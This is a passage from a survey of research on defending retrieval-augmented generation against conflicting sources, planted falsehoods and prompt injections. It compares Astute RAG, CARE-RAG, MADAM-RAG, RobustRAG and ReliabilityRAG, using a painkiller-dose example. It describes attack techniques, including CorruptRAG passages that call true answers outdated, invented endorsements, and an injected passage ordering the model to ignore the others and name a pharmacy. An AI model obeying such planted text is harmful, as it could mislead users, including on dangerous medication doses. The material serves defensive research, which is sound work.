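| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With the ordinary prompt, the model mishandled nearly two thirds of the questions with conflicting opinions. In a sample of failures, it either gave a single viewpoint or leaned strongly towards one. Labelling the conflict first doubled the success rate on these questions. It also made the model slightly worse on questions without conflict, perhaps because the model sometimes detected disagreement anyway.

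Supplying the correct label improved the models' behaviour by 24 percentage points on average. For questions with only one correct answer, the label had little effect on how often the models included that answer, which stayed between 86% and 94% across all models and prompts. A test that checks only for the correct answer would therefore miss most of the problem.

The benchmark has only five cases of misinformation, too few to measure how well a model rejects falsehoods, and none of its tests involved planted passages or injections. It also gives each question a single label, which doesn't fit the painkiller question because that combines a real difference of opinion with a planted falsehood. An attacker might influence the label, because a forged update like CorruptRAG's could pass for a change over time.

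### Misleading posts from the web

The RAGuard benchmark, which is unrelated to two defences of the same name, takes its documents from Reddit, where misleading text is much more common. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) introduced the benchmark, using claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024 and verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The researchers reduced PolitiFact's six-point scale to true and false, leaving out the grades in between. They then retrieved Reddit documents for the claims and used a language model to help sort them into supporting, misleading and unrelated.

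A document counts as misleading if it misleads a model, so the dataset can grow without human annotators and target weaknesses specific to language models. But low scores on these documents are harder to interpret, because the documents were selected for misleading a model. The scores can show how much damage such documents do, but not how often an ordinary search would return one.

RAGuard is useful because people wrote these posts for other people, not for a retriever. For the same reason, it can't test how a system would handle text that an attacker had optimised. SafeRAG, a security benchmark, includes a conflict task with passages written as attacks. RAGuard's true-or-false verdicts also don't allow for an answer that sets out several legitimate positions.

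### What makes one passage more convincing

When passages conflict, their wording as well as their content can affect which one a model relies on. Models tend to rely on coherent chains of evidence and on model-generated text, and both tendencies help an attacker who uses a language model to write the planted passages. Xu and colleagues point out that many defences screen for text that seems out of place, while newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the corpus.

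Apparent authority can also influence a model. The best-known study on this, *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), examines cases where the user's prompt contradicts the database, so it doesn't show that a model prefers an authoritative passage to an ordinary one. The team calls the models' tendency to trust the user's prompt authority bias. For example, a user might ask whether it is safe to take another tablet "since the limit is 8 grams", and the model might accept that figure even though the retrieved guidelines give 4. The team's remedy, a method called CDEQ, made the systems significantly more robust.

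*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) tested how Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 cite documents labeled as written by a human or by a language model. The models were more likely to cite documents with a "human" label, even when a language model had written them.

Evidence from outside RAG suggests that a claim of expertise has a similar effect. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), researchers gave models suggested answers to questions and attributed them to human experts, friends or other language models. The suggestions were no better than chance on average, but the models changed their answers much more often when the suggestions supposedly came from experts, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. The effect was stronger when more experts agreed, which would help an attacker who can invent several.

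However, these preferences are not consistent. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when they had to rely on one of the two, they tended to choose the algorithm, even when the human experts had performed better.

*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) is more reassuring about models' preference for generated text. When a human-written passage was false and the model's own passage was true, GPT and Llama preferred the true one in 68% to 81% of cases. But the test doesn't show whether they preferred it because it was true or because they had written it. When both passages were false, the models tended to prefer their own.

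Filtering passages by the authority of their source can also make RAG answers considerably more accurate, as Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *AuthorityBench*. But the evidence of authority has to come from outside the passage, since an attacker can invent endorsements in the text, as in the AuthChain attack.

### Astute RAG compares passages with the model's memory

Astute RAG uses the model's parametric knowledge as an additional source. The model first writes up to m passages from memory, and may write fewer or none if it has nothing reliable to add. Ordinary code then combines these with the retrieved passages:

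I = M(q, m)

D = E ⊕ I

Here q is the question, M is the model, E is the set of retrieved passages, I is the set written from memory, and D is the combined set. A label on each passage records whether it came from memory or from retrieval.

Next, the model groups passages that agree, identifies conflicts between the groups and discards irrelevant material. It can repeat this step to refine the groups. Finally, it proposes an answer from each group, compares how reliable the answers seem and chooses one.

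In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. From memory, the model answered Zachary Levi, which was wrong, and one retrieved page appeared to support that answer. Four other pages named Jason Lee. The model gave Jason Lee a confidence of 95%, because several sources agreed, and Zachary Levi 25%. Counting sources led the model to favour the right answer here, but an attacker who planted enough pages could use the same reasoning to make it favour a false one.

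With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Astute RAG answered 61.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for ordinary RAG and 54.5% for the model without retrieval. When ordinary RAG and the model without retrieval disagreed, Astute RAG chose the right answer in about 80% of cases. The improvement with Gemini 1.5 Pro was similar, from 53.7% with ordinary RAG to 59.2% with Astute RAG.

Wang, Wan and colleagues also tested a worst case in which all five retrieved passages were unhelpful. Ordinary RAG scored more than 50 percentage points below the same model without retrieval, while Astute RAG came close to the no-retrieval score. This is encouraging for defence against poisoning, since the model could fall back on what it had learned in training. But the passages were irrelevant and noisy search results, not text written by an attacker, and the fallback only works if the model can answer correctly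 without retrieval.

Removing the labels that mark text as coming from memory or retrieval lowered accuracy only slightly, from 59.2% to 58.6%. The labels don't distinguish a medicines regulator from an attacker's website, because both count as external. The Astute RAG paper tested neither poisoning nor injection, but other researchers have since tested the method against a single planted document.

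### CARE-RAG writes a conflict report

CARE-RAG, introduced in *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025), also compares retrieved evidence with parametric knowledge, but uses a separate model for the comparison. The main model first answers the question from memory several times. Each new prompt includes the previous answers and instructs the model to give a different one, which exposes any uncertainty in its parametric knowledge. The model then condenses the retrieved passages to their main factual claims and removes what looks irrelevant.

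A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, compares the two sets:

(δ, r) = C(q, Eₘ, Eᵣ)

C is the conflict detector, Eₘ contains the answers from memory, and Eᵣ contains the condensed retrieved evidence. The detector outputs δ = 1 for a conflict or 0 for none, and an explanation r. It learned this from examples labelled by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. The main model receives both sets of evidence and the explanation, then writes the final answer. If it can't resolve the conflict, the method encourages it to express the remaining uncertainty.

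On Natural Questions, CARE-RAG with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched an accepted answer 63.9% of the time, against 40.3% for ordinary RAG. The best competing method, InstructRAG, reached 59.7% by having the model explain how the passages support its answer. The conflict report accounts for only a small part of CARE-RAG's advantage. Removing it lowered scores by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points across two models and three datasets.

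The researchers also found that some answers in the datasets were out of date. They checked 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and corrected the accepted answers for 240 of them, about four fifths of those because the facts had changed. Before the correction, a system could lose marks for giving the current answer. This is a reason to be cautious about any score on older question sets, including those in poisoning experiments.

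One weakness of CARE-RAG is that its main model condenses the retrieved passages before they reach the detector, and may remove a minority view as misleading. In the painkiller case, the specialist society's figure of 3 grams could be lost this way, and the detector would then find no conflict. The scores would not reveal this, because they measure whether responses match accepted answers, not whether they describe disagreements fairly.

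The researchers describe CARE-RAG as accurate even in adversarial settings, but they did not test it against planted passages or prompt injections. They acknowledge that it may not fully resolve deliberately constructed conflicts.

### MADAM-RAG gives each document its own agent

Astute RAG and CARE-RAG place all the retrieved passages in one prompt at an early stage. MADAM-RAG, by Wang and colleagues (a different team from Astute RAG's), keeps them separate at first. The team designed it for questions such as Michael Jordan's year of birth, where the system has to keep two answers and drop a third. It works as follows:

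1. Each document dᵢ goes to a separate agent, which is a copy of the same language model. The agent answers the question q from that document alone.
2. An aggregator, also a language model, reads all the agents' answers and writes a combined answer y with an explanation e.
3. Each agent receives y and e, looks again at its own document, and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The aggregator combines the new answers. The process ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

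In symbols, the answer of agent i in round t is

rᵢ⁽¹⁾ = L(q, dᵢ)

rᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = L(q, dᵢ, y⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, e⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) for t > 1

where L is the language model. The aggregator computes (y⁽ᵗ⁾, e⁽ᵗ⁾) from all the answers in round t. Because every document has its own agent, an answer that appears in only one document still gets a hearing.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues created RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. Each question has one to three valid answers, and one to three documents support each answer. Each question also comes with up to two false documents and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. The team made the false documents by replacing the correct answer in a real document with a plausible wrong one. The average question has 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer.

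A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and none of the false ones. The table also includes two earlier datasets that test the problems separately, FaithEval for misinformation and AmbigDocs for ambiguity. "Ordinary RAG" means putting all the documents in one prompt.

| Model | Method | Misinformation (FaithEval) | Ambiguity (AmbigDocs) | Combined, with noise (RAMDocs) |
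|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary RAG | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Ordinary RAG | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6% | 39.8% | 20.8% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary RAG | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| | Astute RAG | 34.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

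With all three models, Astute RAG rejected misinformation better than ordinary RAG but did worse on ambiguous questions. The gap on ambiguous questions was largest with GPT-4o-mini, where ordinary RAG scored 51.5% and Astute RAG scored 15.0%. Astute RAG always chooses one answer at the end, which helps when the other answers are false but leaves out correct answers when a question has more than one.

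MADAM-RAG improved on ordinary RAG in every column, so the trade-off can be avoided. But its advantage shrinks when the problems occur together. With Llama, it gained 15.8 percentage points on misinformation and 4 on ambiguity, but only 1.8 (about nine questions out of 500) on RAMDocs. Wang and colleagues report no score for noise alone, so it isn't clear how much the irrelevant documents add to the difficulty.

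The strict scoring explains some of the low RAMDocs results, because a response that omits one of three valid answers gets no credit. Wrong answers are also a problem, since only about 69% of the answers that MADAM-RAG listed after three rounds with Llama were correct.

### When false documents outnumber true ones

Wang and colleagues also varied the evidence for 200 questions, each with two valid answers. In one test, they kept one document supporting the first answer and raised the number supporting the second from one to three. All the documents were accurate and relevant. Ordinary RAG's score fell by up to 8%, which the team attributes to models favouring the better-supported answer and leaving out the other. MADAM-RAG's score fell less, which is useful for preserving minority views that may appear in only one or two passages.

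In the other test, each valid answer had one supporting document, and the team added as many as three false ones. The scores of ordinary RAG and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but stayed above the others. Three false documents against two true ones is beyond the limit within which Xiang and colleagues consider the task tractable, so some decline is to be expected.

A minority answer is easier to recognise in RAMDocs than in the painkiller case. The valid answers in RAMDocs are about different people or things with the same name, so they don't contradict each other, and the text usually contains clues that tell them apart. In the painkiller case, by contrast, the specialist society and the national guidelines give different limits for the same drug. The false documents in RAMDocs are also simple. Each is a real text with a changed answer and contains nothing to discredit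 the other sources. MADAM-RAG's results therefore don't show whether it can keep a contested opinion while rejecting a persuasive falsehood.

### One planted passage against the debate

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested his own version of MADAM-RAG against text written to persuade. He compared it with ordinary RAG, an agent that could run several searches, and a recursive language model, which writes code to search through a large body of text and calls itself on selected parts. All four systems used GPT-5-mini and were tested on 921 Natural Questions queries for which the top ten results included a passage with the correct answer.

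Korn planted one false passage per question, either a plain false statement in the style of an encyclopedia or a passage that used CorruptRAG's technique of calling the correct answer outdated. The success rates below cover only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and for which it retrieved the planted passage.

| Design | Correct answers without an attack | ASR, plain false passage | ASR, CorruptRAG passage |
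|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent with repeated searches | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| MADAM-RAG (Korn's version) | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The false claim that other sources were outdated made the attack on ordinary RAG much more effective but hardly changed the result for MADAM-RAG, possibly because the agents with genuine documents never saw the planted passage, only the answer that another agent drew from it. However, even without that claim, a false passage fooled MADAM-RAG nearly half the time, about three times as often as it fooled the agent that ran several searches. Separating the documents seems to have reduced the effect of the persuasive wording without helping the system choose between conflicting claims.

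MADAM-RAG also failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions when there was no attack. Korn warns that his version may be partly responsible. Between rounds, his agents read each other's full responses instead of the aggregator's summary, which matches the original team's published code but not its paper. The documents may be another cause. About 70% of the documents in RAMDocs support a valid answer, whereas Korn required only one useful passage among ten. Agents with irrelevant passages would have had nothing to contribute, and the aggregator may have treated their responses as a sign of uncertainty.

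The recursive model did best, perhaps because it had much more genuine evidence. It received about 2,600 passages for each question, so the single planted one made up a tiny share of the text. Korn's experiment can't separate this effect from the benefit of checking passages with code. An attacker who planted more passages might do better. Korn also didn't adapt any of the attacks to a particular design.

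### What reading passages together exposes

When a system compares passages, an injection in one of them can affect how it treats the rest. In Astute RAG, an injected command could instruct the model to put every other passage in the irrelevant group. In CARE-RAG, a command could instruct the model to leave certain claims out of the condensed evidence, so the conflict detector would never receive them. Neither attack would need a false claim about the subject of the question.

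MADAM-RAG gives such a command less direct influence, because only one agent reads the document that contains it. But that agent could repeat the command in its answer, and the aggregator, which reads the answer, might include the command in the explanation that goes to every agent in the next round. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this happens, and Korn's planted passages contained false claims, not commands to the agents.

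On the painkiller question, Astute RAG would probably choose 4 grams, because that figure has the most support and is likely to match what the model learned in training. That would exclude the planted figure of 8 grams, but also the specialist society's figure of 3. MADAM-RAG could report both 3 and 4 grams if its aggregator treated the society's advice as legitimate. The prompts from Cattan and colleagues could help it present that disagreement neutrally, but only after something had ruled out the 8-gram pages. If an attacker copies the society's style and apparent credentials, these methods may all be unable to tell the society's advice from the planted figure using the text alone.

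## What can be proved

Xiang and colleagues proved that some answers from their design, RobustRAG, stay correct no matter what a limited number of malicious passages contain, so the guarantee covers both planted falsehoods and prompt injections. The guarantee weakens when honest sources disagree, and the voting rules it relies on tend to drop minority views from the answer.

### Answering from each passage separately

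RobustRAG uses isolate-then-aggregate. It divides the k retrieved passages into groups of ω adjacent passages and runs the generator on the question with each group separately. Ordinary code then combines the answers. Each passage belongs to only one group, so k′ malicious passages can corrupt at most k′ answers. Ten passages produce ten answers when ω = 1, but when ω = k, all the passages share one prompt and a single malicious passage can corrupt the only answer.

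The combining step also has to resist manipulation. RobustRAG does this step with code that only counts votes or words, or adds up probabilities, whereas MADAM-RAG uses a language model.

Multiple-choice questions need only a majority vote. Free text is harder, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues therefore propose two other methods. Keyword aggregation works as follows:

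1. The generator answers from each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant. The code discards those replies, which leaves n answers.
2. The code extracts the informative words and phrases and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count.
3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches the threshold μ = min(α·n, β). For short factual answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3.
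4. The generator receives the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without the passages, and writes the final answer.

Decoding aggregation builds the answer one token at a time. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system adds these up across passages. If the top token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a margin η, the system adds that token to the answer. Otherwise it uses the token the model would choose without any passages. No probability exceeds 1, so a malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. This method suits longer answers, which lose too much information when reduced to keywords.

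### When a majority vote is safe

Suppose an attacker controls two of ten passages. Of the eight benign passages, six support answer A and two support answer B. The attacker's best move is to make both malicious passages support B, but A still wins the vote 6 to 4. If the benign passages split 5 to 3 instead, the same move produces a 5–5 tie and the guarantee fails.

The general condition is

a − b > k′

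where a is the number of honest votes for the leading answer and b is the number for its closest rival. When the condition holds, no wording in the malicious passages can change the result.

| Honest votes for A | Honest votes for B | Malicious passages | Worst case | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 6–4 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5–5 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5–5 | No |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 7–3 | Yes |

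The third row is the painkiller case, with 4 grams as A and 3 grams as B. In the case as described, 4 grams would still win with five votes, while 3 grams and 8 grams would get two each and the pharmacy one. But a guarantee must also hold if the attackers put all three of their votes behind 3 grams.

If every honest passage supports either A or B, then a = k − k′ − b, and the condition becomes

k′ < k/2 − b

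Each honest dissenter therefore reduces the number of malicious passages the vote can tolerate by one. With ten passages, the vote can tolerate four malicious ones if there are no honest dissenters, two if there are two dissenters, and none if there are four. Each irrelevant passage lowers the limit by half a passage.

### Extending the guarantee to free text

An attacker who adds k′ passages pushes the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones out of the top-k. The calculation, called certification, therefore starts from the k − k′ honest passages that remain. For keyword aggregation, it counts the keywords in the answers generated from those passages. A keyword always survives if it reaches the threshold on these honest answers alone, and never survives if it is more than k′ votes short. The attacker controls whether the other keywords survive. The software tries every combination of these keywords,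 has the generator write an answer from each combination, and records the worst score. If there are more than 15 of them, which would mean at least 65,536 combinations, it treats the question as having no guarantee.

The threshold also has to be higher than k′, or a word supported only by malicious passages could reach the final prompt. With the settings for short answers, the threshold is 2 when all ten passages produce an answer but only 1 when five do, which lets through every keyword from a single malicious passage.

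For decoding aggregation, let A and B be the totals of the two leading tokens across the honest passages. The malicious passages can change the gap between them by at most k′, which gives these cases:

- If A − B > η + k′, the system always outputs the leading token.
- If |η − k′| < A − B ≤ η + k′, it outputs either the leading token or the one the model would choose without passages.
- If 0 < A − B ≤ η − k′, it always outputs the token chosen without passages.
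- Otherwise there is no guarantee.

The software follows both branches wherever two tokens are possible and scores the worst complete answer. Some long answers had more than a thousand branches, so Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100, which makes those results estimates rather than proofs.

Certification requires the correct answer and a set of passages that researchers assume to be honest. Researchers therefore have to do it in advance on a test dataset, and users can't use it to check whether the answer on their screen is safe.

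### How much RobustRAG can guarantee

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of several datasets, with ten Google results per question and one malicious passage allowed. Models can seldom answer the questions in RealtimeQA from memory because they are about current events. With Mistral and Llama 2, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, 31% to 38% on the open version, and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. The next table gives results for majority voting on the multiple-choice questions and keyword aggregation on the other tasks. The biography scores come from a language model that rated each text out of 100.

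| Task | Model | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Llama 2 | 79.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| RealtimeQA, open | Llama 2 | 61.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 2 | 57.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |
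| Biographies | Llama 2 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

On short factual questions, RobustRAG barely reduced Llama 2's clean accuracy, but GPT-3.5 lost nine percentage points on open RealtimeQA. The losses were larger for biographies, because a list of keywords leaves out much of what a good biography needs. Mistral lost seven points with decoding aggregation. Grouping the passages in threes removed that loss but lowered certified accuracy.

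Certified accuracy on open questions is about half that on multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because few passages are useful. A later study of the same 100 RealtimeQA questions found that only 26% of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer word for word. With two or three useful passages out of ten, useful passages can outnumber malicious ones by only a small margin. Multiple-choice options probably help the model find the answer in passages that word it differently.

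The guarantee weakens as the attacker gains control. With three malicious passages out of ten, certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was above 50%, but with five it was zero. Certified accuracy also fell when the attacker could rewrite any one of the original passages instead of adding a new one, from 71% to 59% on the multiple-choice questions and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions with decoding aggregation.

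With ten passages, keyword aggregation calls the generator eleven times instead of once. But each call handles little text, and many can run in parallel, so RobustRAG took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Decoding aggregation was impractical with GPT-3.5 because it needed a separate call for every token of every answer.

### An injection gets one vote

Passage 10 of the painkiller case contains an order to ignore the other passages. Under isolation, the model reads each passage in a separate prompt, so the order can't affect how it reads the guidelines. The model may still obey and name the pharmacy, but that produces only one vote, which has no more weight than a vote for a false dose.

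Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG against a passage that repeated an instruction ten times, telling the model to output the attacker's answer whenever the user's question came up. With Mistral and Llama 2, this injection succeeded on 66% to 97% of factual questions against ordinary RAG and on 5% to 15% against RobustRAG. Planted falsehoods succeeded about as often as injections against RobustRAG, which is consistent with the explanation that isolating passages makes a command no more effective than a false statement. For biographies, RobustRAG reduced the injection's success rate from at least 98% to zero.

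With keyword aggregation and Mistral, accuracy on open RealtimeQA was 72% under injection, while certified accuracy was 38%. The strongest possible attack with one added passage would leave accuracy between those figures. The low threshold may explain some of the successful attacks, since one malicious passage can pass it when few others produce an answer.

The guarantee covers only the text of the answer. If the separate copies of the model could send emails or run programs, one of them could carry out an injected command before the copies voted. An agent would also need limits on the actions retrieved text can trigger.

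Isolation also matters more than using different models. Mohanty and colleagues point out that models reading the same passages can all be wrong together, so their votes aren't independent. In their design, which pools the passages, poisoning could succeed at a share as low as 21%.

### Finding a consistent set of passages

RobustRAG assumes that attackers can choose any rank, and it gives every passage the same weight. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) takes the search engine's ranking into account, because search companies have spent more than two decades learning to keep manipulated pages out of the top results.

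ReliabilityRAG first has the generator answer from each passage separately and removes passages that lead to "I don't know". A smaller model then estimates the probability that each pair of answers contradict each other. If that probability is at least 0.5, the system links the two passages in a "contradiction graph". It then finds the largest set of passages with no links between them (a maximum independent set). If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. In the paper's example, passages 1, 2 and 3 tie with passages 1, 2 and 5, so the system chooses 1, 2 and 3. Finally, the generator answers from the original text of the chosen passages together.

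If the comparisons are perfect, the system provably selects exactly the honest passages whenever they are in the majority. The proof assumes that honest passages never contradict each other, so they form a consistent set of more than k/2 passages. A malicious passage contradicts every honest one, so any consistent set that contains it has at most k′ members, which is fewer than k/2.

Another theorem allows for mistakes in the comparisons. If at most a fifth of the passages are malicious and the error rates stay below certain limits, the chance of selecting a malicious passage shrinks exponentially as k grows. The limits are strict. With m honest passages, the error rate between honest answers must be below 1/(2m), which is about 6% for eight passages and 1.25% for forty. The comparison model is wrong on about 9% of a standard test and 30% of a deliberately hard one, although those tests don't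 measure exactly the same kind of error. In 5,000 simulated graphs for each setting, with 5% errors between honest answers, the system almost never selected a malicious passage until about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were malicious.

Both the theorem and the simulations assume that the errors are independent, which is doubtful when an attacker chooses the wording. If all the honest passages give the same answer, a reply worded to avoid contradicting one of them probably won't contradict the rest. Shen and colleagues tried such an attack, using a malicious passage that made the model answer "A or B", where A was correct and B was false. When the passage ranked first, it got into the selected set for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary injection. Accuracy didn't fall, because the final generator usually chose A.

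That test used a version for longer lists, which repeatedly samples small groups of passages, favouring passages that rank higher. If malicious passages hold a share w of the total weight, a sample of s passages is clean with probability (1 − w)ˢ. For w = 0.1 and s = 2, that is 81%. The theorem gives at least a 97.9% chance that half or more of 20 samples are clean. The 61.4% result shows how far practice can depart from this calculation. Shen and colleagues explain that a top-ranked malicious page gains influence when many of the other pages are irrelevant and drop out.

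In their main tests, one of ten passages contained an injection. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Natural Questions: no attack | Injection ranked first | Injection ranked last | Biographies: no attack | Injection ranked first | Injection ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Astute RAG | 59.0% | 58.0% | 55.4% | 59.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 |
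| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all of the original quality, especially for biographies, because its generator still reads full passages. Astute RAG also did well in this table. But with the small model Llama 3.2 3B, its accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 66% to 3% when the injection ranked first, so its defence against conflicting claims doesn't reliably protect it from injected commands.

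The full passages also create a risk that RobustRAG avoids. An answer that names a pharmacy doesn't contradict the claim that the limit is 4 grams, so passage 10 could join the set of national guidelines, and its command would then appear in the same prompt as them. Shen and colleagues argue that an attack achieves nothing unless its answer conflicts with the honest ones. That is reasonable for an attack that gives a false dose, but less so for one that inserts an advertisement, which their tests of factual accuracy might not detect.

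### What majority rules cost

On the painkiller question, ReliabilityRAG would drop both minority figures, as a simple vote does, since the five guideline passages form the largest consistent set. The system would leave out the society's page even if it ranked first, because rank is used only to choose between sets of equal size.

Keyword aggregation has a different problem. With ten answers, the threshold is two votes, so 3, 4 and 8 grams all pass, while the pharmacy, with one vote, does not. The final generator receives the three doses without counts or sources, so it has to choose among them from its own knowledge. Raising α to 0.3 would raise the threshold to three votes, and only 4 grams would pass.

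Shen and colleagues acknowledge that questions with several valid viewpoints may have no consistent majority. They suggest a future system could look for several highly ranked sets and summarise each perspective. Such a system could preserve an honest minority view, but it would also need a way to exclude a planted one.

Questions that depend on several passages are also difficult. Suppose someone asks where a film's director was born, and one passage names the director while another gives that person's birthplace. Neither answers the question alone, so both may lead to "I don't know" and be left out of the vote. Larger groups might bring the two passages together, but they reduce the number of votes. Ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, and two malicious passages could corrupt half of them.

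Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a multi-step question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each. Every step then needs its own guarantee. If 38% of steps had one and the steps were independent, both steps of a two-step question would be guaranteed only about 14% of the time.

### The same text from two different authors

A more basic limit applies to any system that receives only text. Xiang and colleagues come close to stating it when they require honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. The argument below about minority views is an inference from similar assumptions, not a result from their paper.

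Two situations can have the same question and passages but differ in who wrote them. In the first, a specialist society wrote the two passages that recommend 3 grams. In the second, an attacker wrote them and put the society's name on them, although the society holds no such view. The system's input T is the same in both situations, so its answer must be the same, or have the same probabilities if the model picks its words partly at random. But the right answer includes the recommendation as the society's view only in the first situation.

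Let G₁ be the set of acceptable answers in the honest case, G₂ the set in the planted case, and f(T) the system's answer. If the two sets have no answer in common, then

P(f(T) ∈ G₁) + P(f(T) ∈ G₂) ≤ 1

A system that always reports the dissent is right when the dissent is honest and wrong when it is planted. A system that reports it half the time is right half the time in either case. Better detectors or larger models can't remove this limit, which holds no matter how many honest passages support 4 grams.

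The argument requires that the model's training gave it no useful information about which situation it is in. A model that has learned that 8 grams is dangerous can reject that dose even if the passage looks professional. The harder cases involve plausible claims the model knows nothing about, such as guidance on a new drug. The argument also requires the attacker to write text that an honest dissenter could have written. The newer, fluent attacks that Xu and colleagues describe might do this.

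### Whether provenance breaks the tie

If a system has a trustworthy record showing that the society published the page, as well as the text itself, its input differs between the two situations and the argument no longer applies. As with dates and endorsements, the record has to come from outside the passage, for example from a publisher's digital signature.

Search rank is weaker evidence of the same kind. It can make an attack less likely to succeed, even if it can't identify the author. Outside web search, Shen and colleagues suggest signals such as citation counts and author reputation for academic papers.

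Provenance answers the argument for sources the system can recognise, but it can't always distinguish honest sources from attackers. An honest researcher with a new website may have the same blank record as an attacker with one. An attacker who takes over the society's account could publish under a genuine record. Provenance also doesn't establish whether a claim is right, only who made it.

### Whether reporting both positions is enough

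The other reply is that the right answers may not differ. A system could write that national guidelines set the maximum at 4 grams, and that two pages attributed to a specialist society recommend 3, but that it couldn't confirm where those pages came from. That statement is true in both situations. If it is also an acceptable answer in both, G₁ and G₂ overlap and the limit no longer applies.

For many contested questions this is a sensible response, but it lets attackers get any claim mentioned. A reader who sees 8 grams beside 4 might take the larger dose despite the warning. The system would still fail by the standard of the RAMDocs benchmark, which is that planted claims should not appear at all. Attackers could also plant a different figure on each of several pages, making the useful answer hard to find among unverified positions.

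The system can still weigh the harm of leaving out an honest warning against the harm of repeating a planted one. If the first harm is four times as great, reporting the warning does less expected harm whenever the chance that it is honest exceeds one in five. A false 3-gram limit might leave a patient in more pain than necessary, while a false 8-gram limit could cause an overdose. A system could therefore reasonably mention an unverified lower limit and leave out an unverified higher one.

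## Experiments on filtering and weighing passages

Most passages have no trustworthy record of who wrote them, so researchers have looked for other ways to tell planted text from genuine text. Their defences run after retrieval and either remove suspicious passages or give them less weight. Each defence relies on an assumption about how the two kinds of text differ, for example that planted passages resemble each other or come from unreliable sites. In 2026, several teams published attacks that violate these assumptions.

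### Planted passages that resemble each other

An attacker who wants five passages in support of one false answer usually has a language model write all five, and the results tend to be alike. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, use this resemblance to find them. (They are a different team from SearchInject's.) TrustRAG has two stages:

1. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, splits the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings. If one group is suspiciously tight, the system checks how much wording its passages share. It removes the group only if the overlap is high, which protects honest passages that sit near a single planted one.
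2. The generator writes down what it already knows about the question and compares this with the remaining passages. It discards whatever seems malicious or irrelevant, then answers from its own knowledge or from the retrieved evidence, whichever it judges more reliable.

Stage 1 needs several planted passages to work. When the attacker planted only one passage per question, stage 1 alone lowered the attack success rate (ASR) with the model Mistral Nemo from 68% to 54% on HotpotQA and raised it from 43% to 44% on MS-MARCO. With both stages, the ASR was 11% to 13% on all three datasets, and clean accuracy matched that of the undefended system.

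Almost all the protection against a single passage therefore came from the model's parametric knowledge. Mistral Nemo answered 57% to 70% of these questions correctly without retrieval. Stage 2 would help less with a company's internal documents, as would Astute RAG's fallback on memory.

*GRADA* (2025) rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that a planted passage resembles the question but has little in common with the legitimate passages around it. GRADA links the retrieved passages in a graph, with stronger links between more similar ones. It then ranks them with PageRank, which gives a passage a high score if other high-scoring passages resemble it. A planted passage with weak links drops down the list.

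GRADA cut the attack success rate from 55.7% to 26.1% in one test against PoisonedRAG and from 46.5% to 29.0% in another. Two ordinary rerankers barely changed the rate, because they favor passages that are relevant to the question, and planted passages are relevant. GRADA assumes that planted passages have weak links to the other retrieved passages, which can fail when several planted passages link strongly to each other.

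### Removing the tightest group

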